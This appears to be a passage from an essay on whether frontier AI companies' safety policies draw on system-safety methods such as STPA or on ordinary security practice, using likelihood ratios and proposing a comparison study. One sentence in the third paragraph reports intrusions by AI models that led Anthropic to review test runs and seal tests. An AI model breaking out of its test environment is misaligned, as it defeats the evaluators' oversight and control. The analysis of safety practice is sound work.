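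METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies from twelve companies, which combine evaluations of severe risks with information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before SB 53 existed, so the law can't explain the earliest ones. Ordinary security practice explains part of their content, such as protecting model weights from theft.

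The gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found also fit the security explanation, because an STPA would normally have included the people who write the rules as controllers. But a well-run security department also gives every policy an owner, so the companies may have policy owners and not publish their names.

The timing of some changes suggests that incidents caused them. After intrusions by AI models, Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and worked on sealing tests. It did not attribute either step to a hazard analysis.

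Still, the two explanations overlap. The "blameless postmortem culture" that Anthropic invoked comes from software operations, and software engineers took the idea partly from aviation and healthcare. Some of the thinking behind system safety may have reached AI companies this way, without anyone there citing Leveson or Dekker.

A practice is evidence of borrowing only if it would be less likely without borrowing. Let $B$ be the claim that system safety changed what a company does, and $N$ the claim that the company would have done the same without it. Finding evidence $E$ multiplies the odds of $B$ against $N$ by

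$$\frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid N)}.$$

If a company would monitor its agents with probability 0.95 under $B$ and 0.90 under $N$, finding that it monitors them multiplies the odds of $B$ against $N$ by only about 1.06. An auditor might also look for a register that traces each safeguard to an unsafe control action and names the person responsible. If the probability of finding one is 0.30 under $B$ and 0.02 under $N$, finding it multiplies the odds by 15, while not finding it reduces them only to $0.70/0.98$, or about 71 per cent, of what they were. These invented numbers illustrate why the monitoring that companies advertise is weak evidence of borrowing, and why a missing register would not settle the matter.

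Dates would help to separate the explanations. If a company's records show that a safeguard came from an analysis finished before any legal pressure or recent scandal, neither can explain it. The kind of danger a safeguard addresses would also help. Security teams mainly look for attackers, so a safeguard against correct instructions that arrive too late, or warnings that reach nobody, is more likely to come from hazard analysis.

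A direct comparison would be more convincing. A company could give two teams the same plan for using a coding agent and the same number of hours, then have one team use STPA and the other use the company's usual security review. Independent assessors could record which dangers only one team found, whether managers acted on them, and whether they later occurred.

Something similar has been tried in aviation. According to Thomas's summary in the MIT programme, experts from several aviation regulators and NASA applied STPA in 2024 to real systems that had already passed certification. They found catastrophic design flaws that the usual process had evidently missed, including conditions in which both engines could shut down without any component failing. But Thomas is one of STPA's leading advocates, and he doesn't mention a second team searching the same systems again with ordinary methods,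 which might also have found some of the flaws.
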